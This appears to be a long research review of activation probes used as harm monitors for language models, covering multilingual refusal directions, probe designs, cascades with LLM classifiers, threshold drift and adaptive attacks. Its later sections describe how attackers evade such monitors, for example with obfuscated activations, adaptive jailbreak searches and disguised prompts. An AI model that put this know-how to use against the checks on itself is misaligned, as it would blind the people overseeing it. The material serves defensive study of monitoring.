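Many of these experiments compare harmful requests with ordinary instructions, which differ in topic and wording as well as in harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites a study by Schwarz in which a difference-of-means probe scored an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts from unrelated sources. The AUROC fell to 0.59–0.69 when each benign prompt matched a harmful one in topic and form.

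That drop can be avoided. Balani and Panda used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of the safe ones worded to sound dangerous. (Their paper once calls the 200 prompts safe, apparently by mistake.) Their logistic regression probe, whose training examples included safe prompts that sound dangerous, reached 0.997 in English.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that adding a harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request to a prompt the model would otherwise answer raised refusal rates by up to 49 percentage points across eight models. A refusal direction learned from typical harmful prompts may therefore reflect such words as well as the intent behind a request.

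Most of the models in these studies have 20 billion parameters or fewer, but *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* covers seven open models of up to 72 billion. Its probes identified harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model answered, even when the model went on to comply. Probes can therefore detect harmful prompts in larger open models too. Outside researchers can't check whether harm and refusal are separate in the leading hosted models because they lack white-box access.

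### Refusal and harm across languages

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a refusal direction taken from any language in which a model reliably refuses also works in other languages. Only one of their 14 languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource, meaning it has little text and few tools for training models. Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using machine-translated prompts and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English.

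| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Compliance after strengthening the English refusal direction | Separation of harmful and harmless activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The last column gives the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are tight and distinct and close to 0 when they overlap. English scored 0.356.

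Ivanova also suppressed each language's own direction and measured how much of the remaining gap to full compliance this closed:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The English and Belarusian directions closed more than half the gap in nearly every language tested, whereas the Bashkir direction closed only 1% of it in English. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any of the languages. That seems too strong for Tajik, since the published rates imply that its direction closed about 30% of the gap in English and 63% in Belarusian.

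If a model rarely refuses requests in Bashkir, researchers have few refusals from which to learn a refusal direction. The model's activations may still differ clearly between harmful and harmless requests in Bashkir, or they may barely differ. A monitor that reads those activations could work in the first case but not in the second.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) favors the first explanation. Across three models and 23 languages, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a harm direction learned from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, so a threshold set on English would miss more of them. One or two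 labeled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in four African languages mostly retained less than 10% of the English refusal signal. This finding also fits the first explanation, since the paper measured refusal and not harm.

Balani and Panda replied that Aziz and colleagues had used harmless prompts that were too easy to tell apart from harmful ones. With similarly easy prompts, Balani and Panda's English-trained probe scored 0.977 in Amharic and 0.991 in Swahili. With XSTest, its score fell to 0.561 in Amharic and 0.786 in Swahili but stayed at 0.993 in French.

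Poor translation could explain some of the drop. Safe prompts that sound dangerous often rely on double meanings, which machine translation can lose. Balani and Panda checked overall translation quality by translating the prompts back into English. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same, but the probe's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. Still, losing a single crucial word could barely change an overall score, so prompts written by native speakers would be a better test. Until providers run such tests, they can't assume that a probe trained in English will make up for weaker refusals in Amharic or Telugu.

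## Tests of probes as harm monitors on fixed data

Several teams have tested probes on harmful and benign prompts collected in advance, often comparing them with language models doing the same job. With a few exceptions, these tests did not include attacks designed to get past the monitor, so they are weak evidence of how probes perform against a determined attacker. They are more useful for estimating performance on ordinary traffic, where a good probe detects harm about as well as a small or medium-sized language model and takes almost no compute to run. Probes have trouble mainly with very long prompts and harmless requests that sound dangerous, and their thresholds can become unsuitable when the model changes.

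### How probes compare with language models

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize "high-stakes" interactions, in which the text suggests that significant harm could follow. The training conversations were synthetic, and the activations came from the open model Llama-3.3-70B. On realistic data unlike the training set, the probes did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A workshop version of the paper gives a mean AUROC above 0.91 on such data.

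McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes reduce computation by six orders of magnitude, and a rough calculation gives about the same figure. An activation in the probed model has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe adds about 16,000 multiplications and additions per token. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion, about a million times as many.

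A conversation can be high-stakes without involving misuse, as when a nurse asks how to treat an overdose. A provider could therefore use this probe to choose which conversations to examine, but not which to block.

The probes also performed almost as well on Indonesian text, although they were trained without any. When Wiryadi (2026) translated the test data, the mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 in a Llama model and from 0.897 to 0.887 in a Gemma model. Balani and Panda found much larger drops in Amharic and Swahili, but they used safe prompts worded to sound dangerous, so the two results don't conflict.

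Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models, and using one Claude model to screen another's traffic added about 25% to the running costs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid most of this added cost by reusing the main model's own computations. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 generated from a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 that people had written while attacking other classifiers.

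They scored the monitors with a variant of the AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. An ordinary AUROC gives most of its weight to false positive rates too high for any provider to accept.

| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
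| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe, read after an added question | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About equal to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The compute figures for the first two probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential. The added question is whether the input contains harmful biological information, and it takes more compute because the model has to process the extra tokens. Retraining up to 16 of the final layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

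All the probes in the table read activations from the same model, but one did worse than the smallest separate classifier and another beat a classifier with a relative compute of 2%. The two probes that use the least compute differ only in how they combine token scores.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

Mean pooling averages the token scores over a prompt of T tokens:

score = (1/T) Σ w·h_t + b

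Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each score 4, every other token scores 0, b is 0 and the threshold is 1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 2, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is 0.2, and in one of 900,000 tokens it is about 0.0002. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the averages of harmless prompts vary by far more than 0.0002.

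Cunningham and colleagues' moving-average probe limits how far back the average reaches. It first converts each token's score into a number s_t between 0 and 1, and then computes:

E_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 E_(t−1)

The final score is the highest value that E_t reaches anywhere in the prompt. A single token with a score of 1 raises E from 0 to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875, however long the prompt is. But a harmless run of three or four alarming words can raise it just as high.

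Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. A small neural network first transforms each activation h_t into a vector y_t. The probe then uses a learned vector q to set each token's weight and another learned vector v to set its score:

score = Σ a_t (v·y_t), where a_t = exp(q·y_t) / Σ_s exp(q·y_s)

The weights a_t add up to 1. Most designs run several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add the results. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* describes a version that adds a learned term for the token's position. The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the text. The probe needs to keep only two running numbers per head to update its score as each token arrives.

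In short prompts, attention solves the dilution problem. If q·y is 8 for the 50 harmful tokens and 0 for the others, each harmful token gets about 2,981 times the weight of a harmless one. The harmful passage then receives 99.4% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 14% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, because the small weights of the harmless tokens add up. With the same token scores as before, the result drops from nearly 4 to below 0.6, under the threshold.

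The max of rolling means avoids this by computing a separate average for each short window and keeping the highest. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* introduced the idea to activation probing, as far as its authors knew. Google DeepMind's researchers combined it with attention in their work on probes for Gemini, using windows of ten tokens:

M_t = Σ exp(q·y_s)(v·y_s) / Σ exp(q·y_s), with both sums running from s = t − 9 to s = t

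score = the highest M_t in the prompt

Ten consecutive harmful tokens in the example now produce a score of 4 in a prompt of any length. However, a longer prompt has more windows that could cross the threshold by accident. If each window independently had a one in ten million chance of doing so, the probe would trigger on about 0.01% of harmless prompts with 1,000 windows and about 9% of those with 900,000. Real windows overlap, so these figures are only a rough guide.

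Other probes combine activations across layers as well as tokens. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that such probes, with up to 35 million parameters, were competitive with much larger classifiers on safety and sentiment tests.

### The Gemini tests

The Google DeepMind team tested all these ways of combining token scores on cyberattack requests. It trained its probes on activations from halfway through the model, using just 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 longer conversations that turned malicious. For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

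The team deliberately chose test data that differed from the training data. Such differences, called distribution shifts, occur all the time in a live service. The harmless inputs included ordinary traffic, coding prompts padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens, and questions from experts that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The attacks included long prompts built in a similar way and conversations that became malicious over several turns. For comparison, the team asked Gemini language models to judge the same inputs.

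| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
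| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Max of rolling means with attention (the team's selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 2.21% |

The results for long attacks closely match the dilution calculation. The mean probe missed nearly all of them, and the attention probe missed most. The selected probe missed 3.03%, even though its training data had no long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

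The moving-average probe failed in the opposite way. It caught almost every long attack but also flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts. It flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, though that group seems to have held only 61 conversations, since its published rates are all multiples of 1/61. The same design did well in Anthropic's tests, so a provider can't assume that the best design for one kind of harm will be the best for another.

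The linear probes may have performed poorly partly because of how the team trained them. On a set of public classification tasks, a linear probe from the same training system reached a median AUROC of about 0.81, while earlier researchers' logistic regression reached about 0.95. The team attributes the gap to training settings that it had tuned for larger probes. Those settings could explain some of the errors on short prompts, but they are unlikely to explain why missed attacks rose from 14% to 99% when the prompts got longer.

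The last column gives the weighted error that the team also used to choose its thresholds. The published totals fit this calculation:

error = (50A + 2B + 5C) / 57

A is the average false positive rate on ordinary short and long prompts, B is the average false positive rate on harmless security questions, and C is the average share of attacks missed across five attack groups. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, A is 0.5%, B is 16.9% and C is 11.5%, which gives a score of 2.04%. The selected probe scored 2.64%, although it missed 16.5% of attacks on average. These scores are therefore useful for ranking monitors, but they are much lower than the share of attacks that get through.

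The team's write-up is inconsistent about whether probes beat language models. The team writes that one variant of the selected probe outperformed every language model, but the table lists that variant's error as 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. An earlier weighting, which counted missed attacks one fifth as much, may explain the mismatch. Under that weighting, two of the rolling-mean probes had errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The margins of error are wide, and most of these rankings could change with another set of training runs. The selected probe's lead over both linear designs is firmer, because it beat them in every one of the team's resampling checks.

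A probe that only matched a language model's performance would still be preferable, because it takes much less compute. However, in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of the researchers advised using a language model for most classification tasks and listed efficiency first among the reasons for choosing a probe instead.

Two groups of attacks were closer to what a real adversary would send. On attacks modified with publicly known techniques for evading safeguards, the selected probe missed the fewest, 2.41%, compared with 8.74% for Flash and 10.64% for Pro. On attacks that a language model had disguised, the probe missed the most, 42.46%, compared with 20.65% for Flash and 33.87% for Pro. No monitor in the table was close to reliable against the disguised attacks.

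The team also tested whether an automated attacker benefits from learning which of its attempts failed. An attempt counted as a success only if the monitor passed it and the model's answer was harmful. Over up to ten attempts, an attacker that received feedback did no better than one that started afresh each time. Sharing examples between attackers helped only negligibly. This is mildly good news for providers, but it is weaker evidence about human experts, who may learn more from each failure than this program did.

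Automation also helped the defenders. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the human designs, and it also relied on picking out the highest-scoring tokens.

### Cascades

A cascade uses a probe to classify the easy cases and a language model to classify the rest. The Gemini team's cascade passes requests whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends those in between to the language model.

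The ten requests used earlier to explain thresholds show the benefit of a cascade. The harmless ones scored 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8, and the harmful ones 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.9. No single threshold classifies all ten correctly. With thresholds of 1.0 and 2.1, the probe classifies five correctly and refers the other five to the language model. If the language model judges those five correctly, the cascade makes no errors and calls the language model for only half the requests.

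To choose the thresholds, the team starts with the language model classifying every case. They then reassign cases to the probe from both ends of the scale, at each step choosing the cases that add the least error per language model call avoided. Reassigning cases sometimes reduces the error because the probe correctly classifies some that the language model gets wrong.

The most accurate combination paired the selected probe with Flash, which judged about 8% of the queries, though one passage in the appendix gives about 3%. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone. Because the probe uses very little computation, the pair needed roughly a twelfth of the computation of running Flash on every query. Pairing the probe with Flash worked better than pairing it with the larger Pro at every level of computation. The 8% comes from a test set that contains far more attacks than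 normal traffic does, so the share in a live service could be quite different.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a simpler version with one threshold. Their first stage passes everything that scores low and sends everything else to a large classifier, so the cost is:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless requests that go on to the second stage. If a moving-average probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computation, the second stage uses 100%, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. In these tests, the best first stages cut computation by more than a factor of ten without much loss of accuracy. The moving-average probe was the best choice when the computation budget was under 5%. Anthropic later built a production system, Constitutional Classifiers++, that also uses probes.

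A cascade also reduces false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. A probe refers 5% of the harmless requests to a language model and misses two of the harmful ones. The language model then flags 2% of the harmless requests it receives and misses 5% of the harmful ones. This produces about 1,000 false alarms and 93 correct alerts, so about one alert in twelve is correct. The single monitor in the earlier example caught 90 harmful requests, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts were correct.

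The drawback of using two stages is that both must flag an attack for the system to catch it. If the probe gives a harmful request a low score, the request never reaches the language model, however capable that model is. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers may find a weak first stage easier to get past than a strong classifier, so the gains measured on fixed data might shrink or vanish against people who know the system.

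### Prompts that only sound harmful

A probe could score well by detecting vocabulary alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites a study by Cheng Wang and colleagues in which simple word counts detected malicious inputs as well as probes did, and both failed on new kinds of data.

Tsatsos repeated the comparison on XSTest, in which a safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process and an unsafe one asks how to kill a person. Probes on four open models scored AUROCs of 0.88–0.93, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.73, so the probes were clearly using more than the prompts' wording. But on OR-Bench, which neither the probes nor the text classifier was trained on, the probes fell to 0.67–0.84 and the classifier to 0.64, so the weakest probe led by only 0.03.

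At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, 29–42% of its benign prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The benchmark's labels come from an automated moderation process and will contain some mistakes, but probably too few to explain such a high false positive rate on the benign prompts. A probe with a low false positive rate on general traffic can therefore have a much higher one for people whose work sounds dangerous.

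Thresholds didn't carry over between the two benchmarks. When Tsatsos set them to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, they caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because those prompts received lower scores.

### When the model changes

Providers often replace their models, and a probe would be less worthwhile if it needed new labeled data each time. Tsatsos therefore applied the probes, unchanged, to two successors of each model: a version its developer had trained to follow instructions, and a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that model's output.

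The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

Rotating a probe's direction by 35° lowers its AUROC only slightly. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.93 means that the two averages are 2.09 standard deviations apart. A 35° rotation leaves cos 35°, or 82%, of that gap, which is 1.71 standard deviations and corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89. In the distilled Llama model, where the rotation was 35° and a freshly trained probe scored 0.93, the old probe scored 0.90.

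Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the gap, more than the 82–86% the angles predicted. A probe measures activations only along its own direction, so a rotation that leaves that component unchanged doesn't affect it. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, which suggests that distillation shifts a model's activations in general, not just those related to harm.

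This result is about how well the probes rank prompts, but a deployed monitor also needs a threshold for flagging them. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same thresholds flagged 38–68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, up from 29–42% on the original models.

### Why a good AUROC can hide a bad threshold

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same and so does the AUROC, but more prompts cross a fixed threshold. The ten example requests, with a threshold of 1.5, show how far apart the two can drift:

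| Change in every score | AUROC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.88 | 0% | 80% |
| None | 0.88 | 20% | 20% |
| +1.0 | 0.88 | 80% | 0% |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this in real models. They trained linear probes on open models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced each model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. Their 18 main comparisons covered 16 updates.

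The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-following version. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, which was still the largest AUROC change in the main set of comparisons. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%, so a provider that tracked only detections would have thought the monitor had improved.

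A later update of the same model had the opposite effect. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-following model, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is more dangerous because people can mistake fewer alerts for good news, and missed attacks don't prompt complaints.

It is less certain how common such failures are. In one group of nine comparisons, mostly updates from a base model to a chat model, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight. In a second group, of later chat releases and further training steps, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim caution that the groups also differed in prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the contrast. A provider's move from one chat model to the next is more like the updates in the second group.

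Safety training seemed to disturb the threshold more than other training did. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on a general set of instructions and on two safety datasets, for the same number of steps. The error in the false positive rate was five to seven times as large after safety training. They tentatively suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful. If that holds more widely, a developer who improves a model's refusals will need to recheck the monitor.

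If a probe's scores on benign prompts follow a bell curve, a small shift in those scores can greatly increase the share of prompts flagged. A threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts sits 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. If an update raises the average by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above it and flags 9.2%. If the standard deviation also grows by a fifth, the threshold flags 13.4%. Shire and Kim found that the average and the spread accounted for most of the change in the share flagged. In the second group of updates, a calculation based on those two numbers came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, which covered several layers per model. Among the 22 comparisons where the rate had clearly changed, the calculation was that close in 77%.

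Even without an update, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful detection at a strict threshold. The probe for the original Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.917 but missed 60% of harmful prompts when it flagged 1% of benign ones. On another dataset, a probe for the same model reached 0.970 and missed 29%.

### Checking and resetting the threshold

A provider can easily correct a shifted threshold without labeling new data. It can run a stored set of benign prompts through the updated model, measure the share that the probe flags, and adjust the threshold until that share matches the target false positive rate. In Shire and Kim's first group of updates, doing this with 1,000 stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target, on average.

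They also tested a check that estimates the new false positive rate from the average and spread of the scores on the stored prompts. Across the layers they examined in the first group, it flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and correctly cleared 89.8% of the other cases. A check based on the AUROC flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. A general statistical test for any change in the scores flagged 96.6% of them but cleared only 54.3% of the other cases, so it would often have raised false alarms.

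Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. After the worst Mistral update, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. Between the update and the reset, it caught 79% but also flagged 15% of benign prompts. Tsatsos found that a threshold that fits one collection of prompts may not fit another, so the stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic the monitor receives.

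Only the defender has to do this upkeep. Scoring a thousand prompts after each update is little work for a company that serves millions of people, but someone has to remember to do it.

### Numerical noise

A probe's classification can change even when the model and the prompt stay the same, because computers round numbers as they calculate. The rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three open models and compared their classifications under different settings. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative and detecting spam, so the results apply to harm detection only by analogy.

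The noise changed only about 0.076% of verdicts, or one in 1,300, for probes that read the prompt. It changed 2.8% for probes that read the model's answer at its twentieth token, mostly because the text itself differed. Rounding occasionally led the model to choose a different word, and the two runs produced different answers from then on. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size gave 25% of answers a different twentieth token. Where the recorded tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched.

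The AUROC again did not reveal the changes, moving by at most 0.05 percentage points, because they went equally in both directions. A provider would see the same overall accuracy from one day to the next while individual users got different outcomes for the same request. Because harm monitors run at strict thresholds on harder cases, Khatri expects them to be more sensitive than these probes.

The noise matters most when someone disputes a flag. If a reviewer sends the original prompt to the model again, the model may give a different answer that the probe doesn't flag. Khatri recommends either using server software whose results don't depend on batch size or running the finished answer through the model again under fixed settings before the probe scores it.

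## Tests against adversaries who adapt to the probe

A probe that catches almost 90% of harmful prompts in a fixed test can catch none once an attacker searches for prompts that get past it. Some newer monitors resist these attacks better, mainly because they use more of the model's computation or rely on a secret key. Most of the attackers in these tests had access that users of a hosted model lack, so the results are better evidence about the worst case than about ordinary misuse of such a model.

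### Why fixed tests overstate security

Researchers often test a defense on a fixed set of attack prompts that worked against earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that this makes building a robust defense look easier than it is, because real attackers change their approach when it fails. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of the possible wordings of a request. It would catch about 99% of a random sample, but an attacker who can check wordings in private needs only about 100 tries, on average, to find one it misses.

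Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this gap for a linear probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* The probe read a middle layer of Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters and fairly weak refusals. It separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. After an automated search adapted the prompts to the model and the probe, the probe blocked none of the 300 adapted prompts. The same threshold blocked 26% of the benchmark's benign prompts, so a lenient threshold does not explain the failure.

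Even the 89% is an overestimate of the protection the probe added, because Vicuna refused most plainly worded requests without it. The probe reduced the share of these requests that produced a harmful answer from 7% to only 3%. For adapted prompts, the share was 74% without the probe and 73% with it.

On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, a similar probe blocked 48 of 100 adapted prompts. These 48 were requests for which the search had found no way past the probe, but even with no probe in place, the search had succeeded on only one of them. A high block rate can therefore consist mostly of attacks that would have failed anyway, and Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the same prompts on the undefended model.

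### Levels of adversary

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack adaptive only if the attacker consults some version of the monitor while preparing the attack. By this definition, rewording a request after the model refuses is not adaptive. The attacker's access to the monitor determines how well they can prepare.

| Adversary | What the attacker works with | Does a user of a hosted model have this? |
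|---|---|---|
| Ignores the monitor (non-adaptive) | The model's answers and refusals | Yes |
| Knows the algorithm but not the key (no-box) | A homemade copy of the monitor | Yes, if the method is public; the copy is better if the underlying model is open |
| Can query the monitor (black-box) | The real monitor's verdicts | Only if the service reveals them |
| Sees everything (white-box) | The weights, the activations and the monitor | No, unless they leak |

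The third level depends partly on how the provider handles flagged requests. Blocking them openly stops the harm sooner but gives an attacker a verdict on each request to learn from. Recording flags silently reveals nothing until the provider acts on them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker was between the third and fourth levels. It could check every candidate prompt against the probe and see the model's probabilities for particular words. It also tried a median of 720 candidates per request, which on a hosted service would leave hundreds of attempts on the provider's records. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, used a median of only 24. It succeeded 21% of the time against the probe and 22% with no defense, so limiting attempts would not have made this probe effective. But this attacker could also check prompts against the probe freely, which a hosted user usually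 can't.

Kramár and colleagues at Google state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that a language model had disguised.

### Attackers who see everything

The main result at the fourth level is that an attacker with enough access can produce obfuscated activations, which look benign to a monitor while the harmful behavior continues. This result first appeared in 2024, and Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) later published it in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*.

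However, Bailey and colleagues report that some probe designs were more robust than others, and that evading the monitor made the model worse at a complex task, writing code in the database language SQL. They call this loss of performance an obfuscation tax. An attacker who needs help with something difficult may therefore get a less capable assistant, though performance on a simple request might not drop as much.

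Giving the monitor more numbers is not enough. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that the detectors in the 2024 work already used thousands of numbers per prompt. They suggest checking whether different parts of the model's computation are consistent with one another.

Derya and Sunar started with JBShield, a detector that flags a prompt only if two separate signals both exceed their thresholds, so it misses an attack if either signal is too low. JBShield's developers had tested it against attacks aimed at their own detector and reported an attack success rate of 0%. Derya and Sunar's stronger attack succeeded 46% of the time on average, and up to 53%, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Even an adaptive test can therefore overstate security if the attack is too weak.

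Derya and Sunar's replacement measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. This produces a fingerprint of 15 numbers, x. The monitor then computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the whole combination is:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average fingerprint of the prompts used for calibration, and Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose there are two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that is 2 above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. A prompt that is 1 above average on one and 1 below on the other has a distance of about 4.5. Neither of the second prompt's numbers is unusual alone, but its distance is larger because the two numbers usually rise and fall together.

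An attacker who knew everything about this monitor succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Derya and Sunar tentatively suggest that this is because suppressing the refusal signal enough to get an answer conflicts with keeping the fingerprint like that of a harmless prompt.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, also follow a prompt through the layers. At each layer, their monitor compares the prompt's activation with those of a fixed set of reference prompts and records how highly the benign ones rank among its nearest neighbors. An ordinary benign prompt might have the ranks 1, 1, 2 and 1 at four layers, while a disguised harmful one might have 30, 22, 3 and 1. Both have rank 1 at the last layer, so a detector that read only that layer would not distinguish them. The monitor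 learns normal sequences of ranks from benign prompts alone and flags prompts whose sequences are unusual.

An earlier detector, which compared activations with a refusal vector, caught almost no attacks by an attacker with full access, even with a threshold that flagged 5% of benign prompts. The new monitor still caught 85% of such attacks on Vicuna. Part of its advantage may come from its use of ranks, which change in jumps and so give an automated search little guidance. A better search could reduce that advantage even if the model's representations stayed the same.

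Both results concern attackers with access that hosted users lack, so they should understate how well these monitors would do on a hosted service. But each monitor's builders also designed the attack on it. JBShield's 0% also came from a test designed by its builders, so the 7% and the 85% are best read as provisional until outsiders have tried to break the monitors.

### Activation watermarking

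Aremu and colleagues designed their monitor for the second level, where the attacker knows the algorithm but not a secret key. Such an attacker can imitate an ordinary probe, so activation watermarking replaces the probe's learned direction with a random one and trains the model to use it.

The provider first uses the key to generate a random direction w with as many entries as an activation. It then fine-tunes the model on harmful and benign responses, so that activations point toward w when the response is harmful and away from it when the response is benign. For each token, the training minimizes:

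harmful response: KL − λ r c

benign response: KL + λ r c

Here c is the cosine similarity between the activation and w. The weight r rises from 0 to 1 over the marked part of the response, because harmful content usually becomes more explicit as an answer goes on. KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. In harmful training examples, the loss applies only after the harmful content starts.

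When the model is in use, the monitor computes a weighted average of c over the whole response, again giving later tokens more weight:

T = Σ r c / Σ r

If four tokens have similarities of −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 and weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then T is 0.39. An unweighted average would be 0.25. The provider uses benign responses to set the threshold, with a false positive rate of 1% in the main tests.

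An attacker who knows all this can build a watermarked copy of the model, but has to guess the key. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.013, so prompts that evade the copy may not evade the real monitor.

Using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Aremu and colleagues compared the watermark with an ordinary probe and two language models trained to detect unsafe text. The table shows how often harmful responses escaped detection under one type of automated attack.

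| Monitor | Secret key | Escaped when the attacker ignored the monitor | Escaped when the attacker used a copy or substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | No | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | No | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Yes | 68% | 37% |

The copy helped only against the ordinary probe, as expected if a retrained probe finds nearly the same direction. With the watermark, prompts that evaded one key also evaded another 24–59% of the time, 37% on average.

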